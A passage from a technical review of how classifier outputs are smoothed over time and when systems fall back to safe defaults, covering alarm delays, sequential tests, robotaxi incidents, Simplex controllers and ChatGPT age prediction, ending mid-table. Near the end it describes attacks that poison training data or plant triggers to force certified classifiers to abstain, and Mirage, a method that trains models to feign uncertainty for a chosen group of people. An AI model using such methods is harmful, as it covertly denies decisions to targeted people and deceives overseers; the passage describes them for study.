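| 0 | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| −1 | 12.5% | 4.0 |

Lowering the exit threshold hardly changes how often the alarm starts, but makes each false alarm last longer. This deadband is useful mainly when the score stays near the threshold.

A wide deadband can also make detection look faster than it is. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculated the mean delay before an alarm when the average reading changes from 0 to 2. With the alarm threshold at 1.5, widening the deadband from 1 to 4 reduced the delay from 0.65 frames to 0.08. But with the wider deadband, the system would be in false alarm about 92% of the time before the fault, so the alarm would usually already be on when the fault occurred.

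### Several frames in a row

An on-delay starts the alarm only after $n$ frames in a row above the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that one frame is above it, and $W_n$ the average number of frames until the alarm starts. The system first needs $n-1$ frames in a row, which takes $W_{n-1}$ frames on average, and then one more frame. With probability $1-p$ that frame falls below the threshold and the count starts again from zero. Therefore

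$$W_n = W_{n-1} + 1 + (1-p)W_n, \quad \text{so} \quad W_n = \frac{W_{n-1}+1}{p}.$$

Starting from $W_0 = 0$, this gives

$$W_n = \frac{1-p^n}{(1-p)\,p^n}.$$

The same formula gives the time between false alarms when no object is present and the detection delay when one is. The table assumes a false-detection rate of 5% per frame and compares two hit rates, the share of frames in which the classifier detects an object that is present.

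| Frames in a row | Frames between false alarms | The same at 30 frames a second | Mean delay, hit rate 0.9 | Mean delay, hit rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.7 seconds | 1.1 frames | 2 frames |
| 2 | 420 | 14 seconds | 2.3 frames | 6 frames |
| 3 | 8,420 | 4.7 minutes | 3.7 frames | 14 frames |
| 4 | 168,420 | 94 minutes | 5.2 frames | 30 frames |
| 5 | 3,368,420 | 31 hours | 6.9 frames | 62 frames |

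With a good detector, requiring three consecutive detections instead of one makes false alarms about 420 times rarer and adds only 2.6 frames of delay. The delay grows much faster with a poor detector, because each missed frame resets the count. If the classifier detects a distant pedestrian in half the frames, the five-frame alarm takes about two seconds on average to go off.

An off-delay works the same way in reverse and clears the alarm only after $m$ frames in a row below the threshold. (A latch goes further and holds the alarm until a separate reset.) With both delays, the average cycle has $W_n(p)$ frames without an alarm and $W_m(1-p)$ frames with one, so the share of time in alarm is

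$$\frac{W_m(1-p)}{W_n(p) + W_m(1-p)}.$$

If the score is centred on the threshold and both delays are three frames, each state lasts 14 frames on average. The output then switches 0.07 times per frame, compared with 0.5 for a single threshold without delays.

Adnan uses this kind of model to choose a delay. In the example, normal readings average 0 and faulty readings average 2, and the alarm needs $n$ readings in a row to start and $n$ to clear. At the threshold of 0.67, the share of normal time with a false alarm equals the share of faulty time without an alarm. An alarm in the first faulty frame counts as zero delay.

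| $n$ | Share of time with the wrong output | Mean delay as printed | Mean delay recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 0.2 frames | 0.3 frames |
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.3 frames | 1.6 frames |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 frames | 3.9 frames |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 frames | 7.1 frames |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 frames | 11.4 frames |

The printed delays are too short because they match faulty readings with a variance of 2, while the error rates match a standard deviation of 2, a wider spread. Adnan wanted at most 4% false alarms, 3% missed alarms and a mean delay of six frames, and chose $n = 4$, but with the recalculated delays, none of the five settings meets all three limits.

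### Counts within a window

A rule that requires $m$ detections in the last $n$ frames tolerates some misses. Edge-TSR's lock, for example, requires three matching readings out of five. Adnan traces the idea to factory quality control. In 1956 the Western Electric Company proposed treating a process as unstable if two of three successive samples were more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, or if four of five were more than one standard deviation away on the same side.

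An alarm that requires three detections in a row needs two intermediate states between "no alarm" and "alarm", one for a single detection and one for two. An alarm that requires three detections in a window of four needs five, because the system also has to record where in the window the detections were. For example, it must distinguish a detection followed by a miss from two detections.

The average waits follow from the same kind of equations as before, with one equation for each state. The false-detection rate is again 5%.

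| Rule | Frames between false alarms | Mean delay, hit rate 0.9 | Mean delay, hit rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 420 | 2.3 frames | 6.0 frames |
| 2 of 3 | 225 | 2.2 frames | 4.7 frames |
| 3 in a row | 8,420 | 3.7 frames | 14.0 frames |
| 3 of 4 | 3,005 | 3.4 frames | 8.8 frames |

With a hit rate of 0.9, requiring three hits in four frames instead of three in a row saves almost no time and makes false alarms two or three times as common. With a hit rate of 0.5, it saves more than five frames. It also gives one-seventh as many false alarms as two in a row, with less than three extra frames of delay. Counts within a window are therefore most useful for small, distant or partly hidden objects, which a classifier often misses.

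### Errors that come in runs

All these figures assume that frames are independent, which is not true of video. A reflection that looks like a pedestrian in one frame will probably look like one in the next, a thirtieth of a second later.

Suppose that 5% of frames still contain a false detection, but each false detection has an 80% chance of being followed by another. False detections then come in runs averaging five frames, and a run starts about once every 100 frames. A run reaches a third frame with probability $0.8^2$, or 64%. Requiring three detections in a row therefore gives a false alarm about every 156 frames, instead of every 8,420.

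Waiting for three frames in a row now reduces false alarms only by a factor of 1.6 compared with acting on the first frame. To get back to one false alarm in about 8,420 frames, the system would have to wait for 21 frames in a row.

Misses also come in runs. If a lorry hides a traffic light for two seconds, a longer window of frames from the same camera does not recover the colour. More frames help only if they contain new information, for example because the car has moved or a second camera has a clear view. The error rate per frame does not show how long runs of errors last, so a designer should measure this on recorded video before choosing a count.

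### Adding up the evidence

Counting rules treat a barely accepted detection and a very clear one alike. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, weights each frame by how strongly it favours one of two explanations. For each new reading $x_t$, the system adds

$$\log \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{object present})}{P(x_t \mid \text{object absent})}$$

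to a running sum that starts at zero. It decides "present" when the sum reaches an upper boundary and "absent" when it reaches a lower one. Between the boundaries the output is undetermined, so the test includes both memory and abstention.

Wald's boundaries depend on the permitted error rates. If $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of deciding "present" when the object is absent, and $\beta$ the permitted chance of the opposite error, the boundaries are approximately

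$$\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad \text{and} \quad \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both error rates at 1%, the two thresholds are $\log 99$ and $-\log 99$, or about ±4.6. At 0.1%, they are about ±6.9, so reducing both error rates tenfold requires only about 50% more evidence.

For a detector with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-detection rate of 0.05, a frame with a detection adds $\log(0.9/0.05)$, or 2.89, and a frame without one adds $\log(0.1/0.95)$, or −2.25.

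| Frame | Reading | Added | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | detection | +2.89 | 2.89 | undetermined |
| 2 | no detection | −2.25 | 0.64 | undetermined |
| 3 | detection | +2.89 | 3.53 | undetermined |
| 4 | detection | +2.89 | 6.42 | present |

A rule requiring three detections in a row would not yet have triggered after these four frames, because the miss reset its count. Without the miss, the test would have reached a decision after two frames. When the object is present from the start, the test takes about 2.5 frames on average.

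The 1% limit applies per decision, not per hour of driving. If the system restarts the test after every decision, it makes a new decision about every 3.3 frames on an empty road. In this example about 0.3% of those decisions are wrong, fewer than the permitted 1%, because the sum usually overshoots the boundary. Even so, the system reports a false "present" roughly every 1,200 frames, or 40 seconds, so one that runs all day needs much stricter boundaries.

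The boundaries can be asymmetric. For a traffic light, a designer might permit a 0.1% chance of calling a red light green and a 5% chance of calling a green light red. The sum must then rise to 6.9 for "green" but fall only to −3.0 for "red".

A designer can add hysteresis to the test by keeping the sum running after a decision, capping it at the two boundaries, and changing the output only when the sum reaches the opposite boundary. With boundaries of ±4.6, a system that has output "present" switches to "absent" only after five frames in a row without a detection.

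The test can also use graded scores. If a classifier is calibrated and trained on equal numbers of both classes, a score of 0.6 adds $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, and a score of 0.9 adds 2.2. Twelve frames at 0.6 are enough to decide "present", although a threshold of 0.7 would reject each one.

That is correct only if the twelve frames are independent. If they all show the same blurred litter bin, the test counts one weak piece of evidence twelve times and gives a nearly certain result. Runs of false detections have the same effect. If each false detection has an 80% chance of being followed by another, most of them lead to a false "present" on the next frame, because two detections are enough to raise the sum from zero to above 4.6.

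### Alarm delays in plants and hospitals

Industrial plants have used deadbands and delays for decades. Dunn and Sands, in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, report that a 1% deadband or a five-second off-delay greatly reduces chattering, though they give no measurements. They count an alarm as chattering if it repeats within a set time, often 60 seconds. A 60-second off-delay turns each cluster of such repeats into one alarm, because the alarm no longer has time to clear between them. The worst cases they mention produced over 100,000 chattering alarms a day, more than one a second. They consider about 12 alarms an hour the most an operator can manage.

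The delays in industrial guidelines depend on the signal. Naghoosi lists 15 seconds for flow and pressure, and 60 seconds for temperature and level.

Hospitals provide more data, mostly on low-oxygen alarms. These alarms use simple limits on a sensor reading rather than learned classifiers, but the delays work the same way. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, recorded what staff did when alarms sounded. Of 1,214 alarms in 200 hours, 23% led to action within five minutes. For the rest, nobody came, or staff in the room did nothing about the alarm. From the recorded durations, they calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of these unanswered alarms, and a 19-second delay 67%.

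The researchers did not test the delays on patients. In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a commentary on the study, the physician Pierson (2009) suggests that a 19-second delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) likewise points out that an acceptable delay depends on how fast the patient is likely to get worse.

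Larger studies have simulated different settings on stored recordings. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* uses 94,575 hours of data from 3,430 patients on general wards. The table gives its projected low-oxygen alarms per patient per day.

| Delay | Limit of 81% | Limit of 85% | Limit of 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
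| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

At an oxygen saturation limit of 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of the alarms. If each second's reading were independent, the extra 20 seconds would remove nearly all of them, even if 90% of readings were below the limit. The smaller reduction is consistent with a low reading being followed by another low reading a second later about 97% of the time. Some of these runs of low readings are real drops in oxygen, and the delay is not meant to remove those alarms.

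In this table, lowering the limit has a larger effect than lengthening the delay. Lowering it from 89% to 85% at a 20-second delay removes 83% of the alarms, but a patient who stays at 87% then never sets one off. If the limit stayed at 89% and the delay were longer, that patient would still set off an alarm, but later.

Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, ran a similar simulation on 962 patient records. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds removed 62% of the alarms. They changed both settings together, so the 62% is not the effect of the delay alone. At the original settings, oxygen saturation returned above the limit within 60 seconds in 71% of alarms, which suggests that many came from movement or brief dips. They warn that longer delays bring diminishing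 returns and could slow the response to real events.

The alarms were also unevenly distributed. At the original settings, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate, and 61% of three-hour periods had no alarms at all. A delay chosen from the average rate would therefore be unnecessary for most patients most of the time and too short for a few.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* found that the benefit of a longer delay depends on the vital sign. As a hypothetical maximum, it estimates that an extra ten seconds might remove 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heart-rate alarms, but only 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms.

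Simulations cannot show how staff or patients respond to new settings. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) changed the settings on live monitors for newborn babies. They counted low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves, 98% of which had needed no action during an hour of direct observation.

| Oxygen limits | Sensor | Delay for low readings | Alarms per patient-hour |
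|---|---|---|---|
| 90–95% | old | 10 seconds | 14 |
| 88–97% | old | 10 seconds | 10 |
| 88–97% | old | 20 seconds | 6 |
| 88–97% | new | 10 seconds | 8 |
| 88–97% | new | 20 seconds | 8 |
| 86–97% | new | 20 seconds | 5 |

In the last row, the delay for high readings was also 20 seconds instead of 10. Overall, alarms fell by 64%, but the effect of the longer delay for low readings is unclear. Alarms fell from 10 to 6 an hour with the old sensor but stayed at 8 with the new one. Each row covers only 30 patient-days, and the babies differed between rows, so chance could explain part of the difference.

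The babies spent half their time in the target oxygen range both before and after the changes. This is reassuring, but time in range does not measure how quickly staff responded to the few dangerous drops. Of the staff surveyed, 37% before the changes and 34% after had seen alarm fatigue delay the response to an urgent situation, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Some monitors vary the alarm delay with the size of the deviation. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a "Smart Alarm Delay" that depends on how far and for how long a reading is past its limit. Like the sequential test, such a rule can react sooner when the evidence is stronger.

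### Repeat suppression in a distress detector

*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned classifier that detects screams and crying through a phone's microphone. It labels two-second clips, and when it detects distress, the phone alerts the owner's friends. The phone then sends no further alerts until a set time has passed without another detection. This is a very long off-delay, and it does not slow the first alert.

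The researchers tested the detector on about 182 hours of recordings from ten volunteers' daily lives. The recordings contained no real screams, so all 2,180 of the classifier's detections were false. The phone would have sent 64 alerts with a 30-minute timeout and 55 with a 60-minute timeout. One volunteer, whose phone often picked up music and television, accounted for 1,197 of the detections but only 14 of the alerts with the 30-minute timeout.

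Sharma and colleagues explain that false detections come in runs because the background sound that causes them often lasts a long time. Such runs make an on-delay less effective, but they suit an off-delay, which merges each run into one alert.

However, a real scream during the timeout produces no new alert. Each of the 64 alerts started at least 30 minutes of suppression, so the phone could have been blocked from sending alerts for about 32 of the 182 hours or longer. With the 60-minute timeout, this rises to about 55 hours. The study could not measure how many real emergencies the timeout would hide. Friends could still check the first alert, but it would contain only the sound of a television.

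### A traffic-light reader with a buffer

*The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a temporal decision step in a self-driving car. For each traffic light, the system stores the last nine detections from its cameras. Each detection counts towards a colour with a weight equal to the detector's confidence. The weight falls to zero over three seconds, and the system halves it if the arrow or other symbol does not match the one on the map. The system then selects the colour with the largest total weight. If several lights control the same lane, it uses the result from the light with the highest confidence for all of them.

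Changing the colour takes three to five new detections, which adds 103 milliseconds on average. Capturing and processing the image takes another 81, so the total reaction time averages 184 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 2.6 metres in that time. The longest delay was 381 milliseconds, or 5.3 metres, for a single light that was hard to see and visible only to the wide-angle camera. The buffer adds so little delay because two cameras, each taking 20 images a second, can supply up to 40 detections a second.

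The car drove itself through Karlsruhe, Germany, for 230 minutes, and the safety driver never had to correct its response to a traffic light. Polley and colleagues checked the first ten minutes frame by frame. Within 120 metres of the lights, the output was correct 99.33% of the time, and the errors in the remaining 0.67% came from the delay after real colour changes.

Beyond 120 metres, the output briefly changed to a wrong colour twice. A branch partly hid the light in one case, and a post did in the other. Such an obstruction can affect several frames in a row, so wrong detections can outvote the correct ones in the buffer. Both cases involved turns with only one traffic light, so the system had no second light to compare it with.

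Polley and colleagues attribute most of the stability to the buffers. They did not compare the results with those from the same drive without buffers, so we don't know how much flicker the buffers removed. Ten minutes is also too short to estimate the rate of rare errors.

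## Falling back to a safe default and returning from it

Designers who choose a safe default also have to decide when the system may return to normal operation, and a bad choice there can undo the benefit of the default.

### Kinds of default

| Default | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious label | A chatbot treats a user of uncertain age as a minor | It restricts many adults |
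| The last trusted state | Apollo repeats the last certain colour of a traffic light | The light may have changed |
| Reduced operation | A car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop | Traffic slows if every light is dark |
| A stop | A car pulls over or halts in its lane | A lorry may be close behind, or a person under the car |
| A simpler controller | A fighter jet levels its wings and climbs | It may already be too low |

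Many systems also ask a person to decide, and use one of these defaults while they wait.

A default that is safe for one machine can be impossible for another. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) compare a car, a drone and a group of fixed-wing aircraft. The car can steer to the side of the road and stop, and the drone can fly to the nearest emergency landing place. The aircraft cannot stop in the air, so they fly in circles that do not cross, giving people time to intervene.

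*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a default that took over from a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This manoeuvre works whatever caused the dive, as long as the jet has enough height to complete it.

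### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why one of the company's taxis pulled over after a collision. The software chose between pulling over out of traffic and staying where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over. Cruise later named a map error as a contributing factor, because the software failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

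Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, put together a timeline from the outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 seconds | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
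| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 seconds | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 6 metres, and without the degraded mode it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to review the decision to move again. Koopman argues that the taxi should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff.

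The choice of fallback depended on another classification, which was wrong. Chow's rule applies here as well. Suppose, for illustration, that we assign a loss of 1 to blocking a lane and 10,000 to driving with a person under the car. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. A few sensor readings seem unlikely to justify that much confidence just after a car has hit a pedestrian.

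Cruise updated the software and reported that the new version would have kept the taxi where it was. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare is unlikely to show up in ordinary road tests.

The pull-over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from the industry recommended practice SAE J3016. Koopman points out that J3016 defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and J3016 does not claim to be about safety. A car that stops with its tyre on someone's leg, as this one did, could still meet the definition.

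US recall rules address a bad fallback after it has happened. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the national road-safety regulator, lists the collision software as defective in all 950 units. Cruise recalled the software even though investigators had found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense, and the software had done what it was designed to do after a side impact.

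### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

A default that works for one car can also fail when many cars in a fleet use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some responses came so late that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

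The difficulty is that the cars fell back for the same reason. Suppose a company has 500 cars and each spends 1% of its time waiting for help, independently of the others. On average five cars are waiting, and the chance that more than 15 are waiting at any given moment is below 1 in 10,000. If a power cut then covers a third of the area, about 167 cars can need help within minutes. A company that planned its support around the average would have about a thirtieth of what it needed.

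A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is hard if the company's software and remote staff handle each car without considering the others.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and reports that they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because a dark light is much less ambiguous when the whole district has lost power. However, the change also means fewer confirmation checks during an emergency, when pedestrians and other drivers behave less predictably. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it is not possible to tell how much of the congestion its cars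 caused.

As the power cut went on, Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. People chose this default for the whole fleet.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to decide when a machine should fall back. An advanced controller, which may be an unverified neural network, normally controls the machine. A simpler baseline controller has been proved to keep the machine safe when it starts from certain states. A decision module checks each action the advanced controller proposes and switches to the baseline controller if the action is too risky.

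To define "too risky", the designers need to know where the baseline controller can still succeed. A system that has not yet failed may already be beyond recovery. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which no controller can save even though it has not yet crashed.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region $\mathcal{R}$ as the largest set of states for which

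$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{U} = \varnothing.$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, $\beta(s)$ is the baseline controller's action, $f$ gives the state one time step later and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states. Every recoverable state is safe, and from any recoverable state the baseline controller leads to another recoverable state.

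The forward switching condition, the test for falling back, must trigger whenever the proposed action $a$ would take the machine out of the recoverable region within one time step, that is, whenever $f(s,a) \notin \mathcal{R}$. The decision module can test this by simulating one step or by calculating every state the machine could reach in one step. A cruder method is to shrink the region by the largest change possible in one step and fall back when the machine leaves the smaller region.

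For example, suppose a small rover's baseline controller brakes as hard as it can, at 2 m/s². The rover needs $v^2/(2 \times 2)$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ m/s, which is 4 metres at 4 m/s. It is travelling at that speed, 4.3 metres from an obstacle, when the advanced controller proposes holding the speed for the next 0.1 seconds. The rover would then be 3.9 metres away and still need 4 metres to stop. The decision module therefore rejects the action and brakes at once, and the rover stops 30 cm from the obstacle. If it braked one step later, it would hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

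This method protects against any mistake by the advanced controller, including mistakes that never appeared in testing, but not against a wrong estimate of the state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the system, and they note that reconstructing it from partial information is prone to error. In a car, learned classifiers supply much of that information. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the decision module computes the distance to the wrong obstacle and approves an action it should have rejected. The Cruise taxi had a similar problem, because its software had no record of a person under the car.

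Verifying a backup controller is also difficult for complicated machines, so Mehmood and colleagues check its plans at every step instead of proving the controller safe in advance. The backup controller proposes a full plan that starts with the advanced controller's next action and ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. If the plan passes the check, the decision module stores it and carries out its first action. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The machine stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the check never passes an unsafe one, even if both controllers are faulty. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the checks the jets stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

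### When to return

In the original Simplex design, once the baseline controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. Because control changes only once, this latch cannot switch back and forth and is easy to analyse. However, a delivery robot that latches at its first near miss will not finish its route.

A manual reset solves this if a person can check that the cause has gone. It suits rare faults in machines where a delay is acceptable, but it suits a large fleet less well because a shared cause can leave many machines waiting for a reset at once.

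An automatic return needs stricter evidence than the fallback did. Suppose the rover returns control as soon as the advanced controller's proposal passes the one-step test. The rover is braking and would stop 30 cm from the obstacle. At 2.8 m/s, holding its speed for one step would use up only 28 cm of that distance, so the proposal passes and the advanced controller takes over. On the next step the proposal fails and the rover brakes again, but it now stops 2 cm from the obstacle.

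Phan and colleagues point out that the return rule does not affect the safety proof, because the decision module keeps checking every action. But the proof assumes an exact model of the rover, so if the brakes are slightly weaker than modeled, 2 cm may not be enough.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that a system can become unstable if it switches too quickly between two controllers, even if each is stable alone. The advanced controller has also just proposed a dangerous action, and it will probably propose another if neither the controller nor the situation has changed. A needless fallback usually causes some delay, whereas returning too early can cause the accident that the fallback prevented.

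Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the neural controller. The first simulates the neural controller for $T$ steps and returns control only if the fallback test would not trigger at any step. The second returns control when the machine is further than a set distance $\epsilon$ from every state in which the test would trigger. (The printed formula uses the distance to the furthest such state, which would allow a return right next to the boundary, but the text makes clear that they mean the nearest one.) In their experiments, the exact values of $T$ and $\epsilon$ made little difference.

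Phan and colleagues also try to train the neural controller to stop proposing unrecoverable actions. While the baseline controller drives, the neural controller keeps proposing actions that the machine does not carry out. A simulator predicts where each would lead, and training penalises those that would leave the recoverable region. In a separate test of this kind of penalty, they trained networks to balance a pole and ran them from 1,000 starting positions. Networks trained with penalties never proposed an unrecoverable action, while those that learned from the baseline controller's corrections proposed one in every run, probably because their training never included the consequences of their own bad actions.

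Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, decide when to fall back and when to return by comparing the safety margin with the most it can shrink in one step. Let $h$ be the margin, such as the rover's spare distance, and $\lambda$ that maximum decrease. The system falls back when $h < \lambda$ and returns when $h > m\lambda$, where $m$ is larger than 1. The range between the two thresholds is a deadband whose width adapts to the situation.

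With $m = 10$, the rover travelling at 2.8 m/s would need nearly 6 metres of margin to return to the advanced controller, because it could lose nearly 0.6 metres in one step by accelerating. At a standstill it could lose only 2 cm, so it would need 20 cm. The rover therefore brakes to a halt 30 cm from the obstacle before the advanced controller takes over again. A fixed requirement of 6 metres would never let the rover return in front of a wall, because braking does not increase its spare distance.

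In this design, each robot in a group falls back and returns on its own. Two neighbours that must keep apart each take half the responsibility, so they don't need to agree on a plan. The proof covers the safety constraints the designers wrote down, such as a minimum distance. It would not rule out a street full of stationary cars, as happened in San Francisco, because the cars do not collide.

### Return rules in 2025 and 2026

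Jäger and colleagues' 2025 pavement delivery robot returns control to its learned controller only when that controller's next action is safe and the backup has been driving for at least a set time, which they call the dwell time. This off-delay is simple to build, but it keeps the backup in control for the full time even after a small disturbance that the backup corrects immediately.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, replace the fixed wait with a condition on the robot's state. They measure how far the robot is from its path, in position and direction, with a single number $V(x)$. The robot falls back if its predicted state lies outside the large region from which a backup can recover. It returns only when

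$$V(x) \le \alpha c,$$

where $c$ marks the edge of a much smaller region around the path and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, shrinks that region further. The robot can also choose between two backups, one that recovers from more states and one that is faster.

For these tests, the researchers replaced the learned controller with a copy of the backup controller, made the copy steer the wrong way, and recorded how far the robot strayed from its path. The limit was 1 metre. The decision module predicted the robot's state a number of 0.05-second steps ahead. The table gives the largest deviation in any configuration on circular tracks, and the largest for the ideal model on random paths.

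| Steps predicted | Ideal model | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

One step was enough in all 4,000 runs with the ideal model, as the theory predicts, but far too little on the real robot, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. Fifteen steps kept the robot within the limit in all 70 interventions. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because even if the interventions were independent, 70 without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

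In the realistic simulation, ten steps had seemed to be enough. On the real robot, ten steps led to three violations, all with two backups and all when the robot used the faster one too early. A second backup lets the learned controller drive in more situations, but it adds another switch that can go wrong.

Changing $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1 had no systematic effect in the simulation. Jäger and colleagues suggest that the extra hysteresis from setting $\alpha$ below 1 may be unnecessary here. The region for returning is already much smaller than the region for falling back, so the system has a wide deadband even when $\alpha$ is 1.

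### Age prediction in ChatGPT

The same difference between falling back and returning appears in software that doesn't control a machine. ChatGPT uses a model to predict whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the user is active. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) states that when the company is not confident about someone's age or lacks information, it defaults to "a safer experience". An earlier OpenAI plan names the under-18 experience as the default. This setting reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual role play, but the account keeps working.

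This default leaves fewer minors unrestricted but restricts more adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system restricts 95% of the minors and 15% of the adults. It then restricts 95 minors and 135 adults, so most of the people in the under-18 setting are adults. These figures are invented, since OpenAI's pages give no error rates, but any system that restricts uncertain cases in a mostly adult population will tend to have this problem.

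According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move an adult's account into the teen setting at any time. The adult can leave by taking a live selfie or showing an identity document to an outside company, Persona. Leaving the setting therefore usually takes much stronger evidence than the statistical guess that put the account there, although the account can also return if ChatGPT itself determines that the user is an adult.

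After a successful age check, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age, which latches the account in the less restricted state. Adults don't have to prove their age repeatedly, but if a child later uses a verified adult's account, the age model will not detect this.

### Forcing a fallback from outside

Anyone who can make a classifier uncertain can trigger its default. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, published by Lorenz and colleagues in 2023, on classifiers that abstain whenever a mathematical check cannot certify the label. The attacker plants altered examples in the training data or adds a trigger to the inputs, so that many inputs fail the check. The attacker need not cause any wrong labels to make the system less available or more reliant on human help, which is expensive.

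Cruder versions of the attack need no access to the training data. If a taxi stops whenever its view is unclear, a person can stop it by covering a camera. A latch makes this easier, because covering the camera briefly keeps the taxi out of service until someone resets it. If the taxi resumes automatically, the attacker has to keep the camera covered.

These attacks also make the usual estimate of a default's downsides unreliable, because how often a system abstains in normal traffic doesn't predict how often it will abstain when someone is trying to make it do so.

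### Abstaining on chosen people

A company that runs a classifier can also misuse abstention. For example, a lender could turn away applicants it has singled out by calling them "uncertain". Rabanser and colleagues train models to do this with a method they call Mirage.

Outside the chosen group, the model trains in the ordinary way. For people inside the group, the training pushes the model's probabilities towards

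$$t(\ell) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{for the correct label} \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{for every other label,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, usually between 0.1 and 0.2. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct label gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still picks the correct label, but a lender that abstains below 0.7 would refuse a decision to nearly everyone in the group.

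The table shows three of the tests. The last column gives the difference between confidence and accuracy in the range of confidence scores the method targets.

| Prediction | Chosen group | Accuracy in the group before | After | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 93.6% | 93.7% | 11 points |
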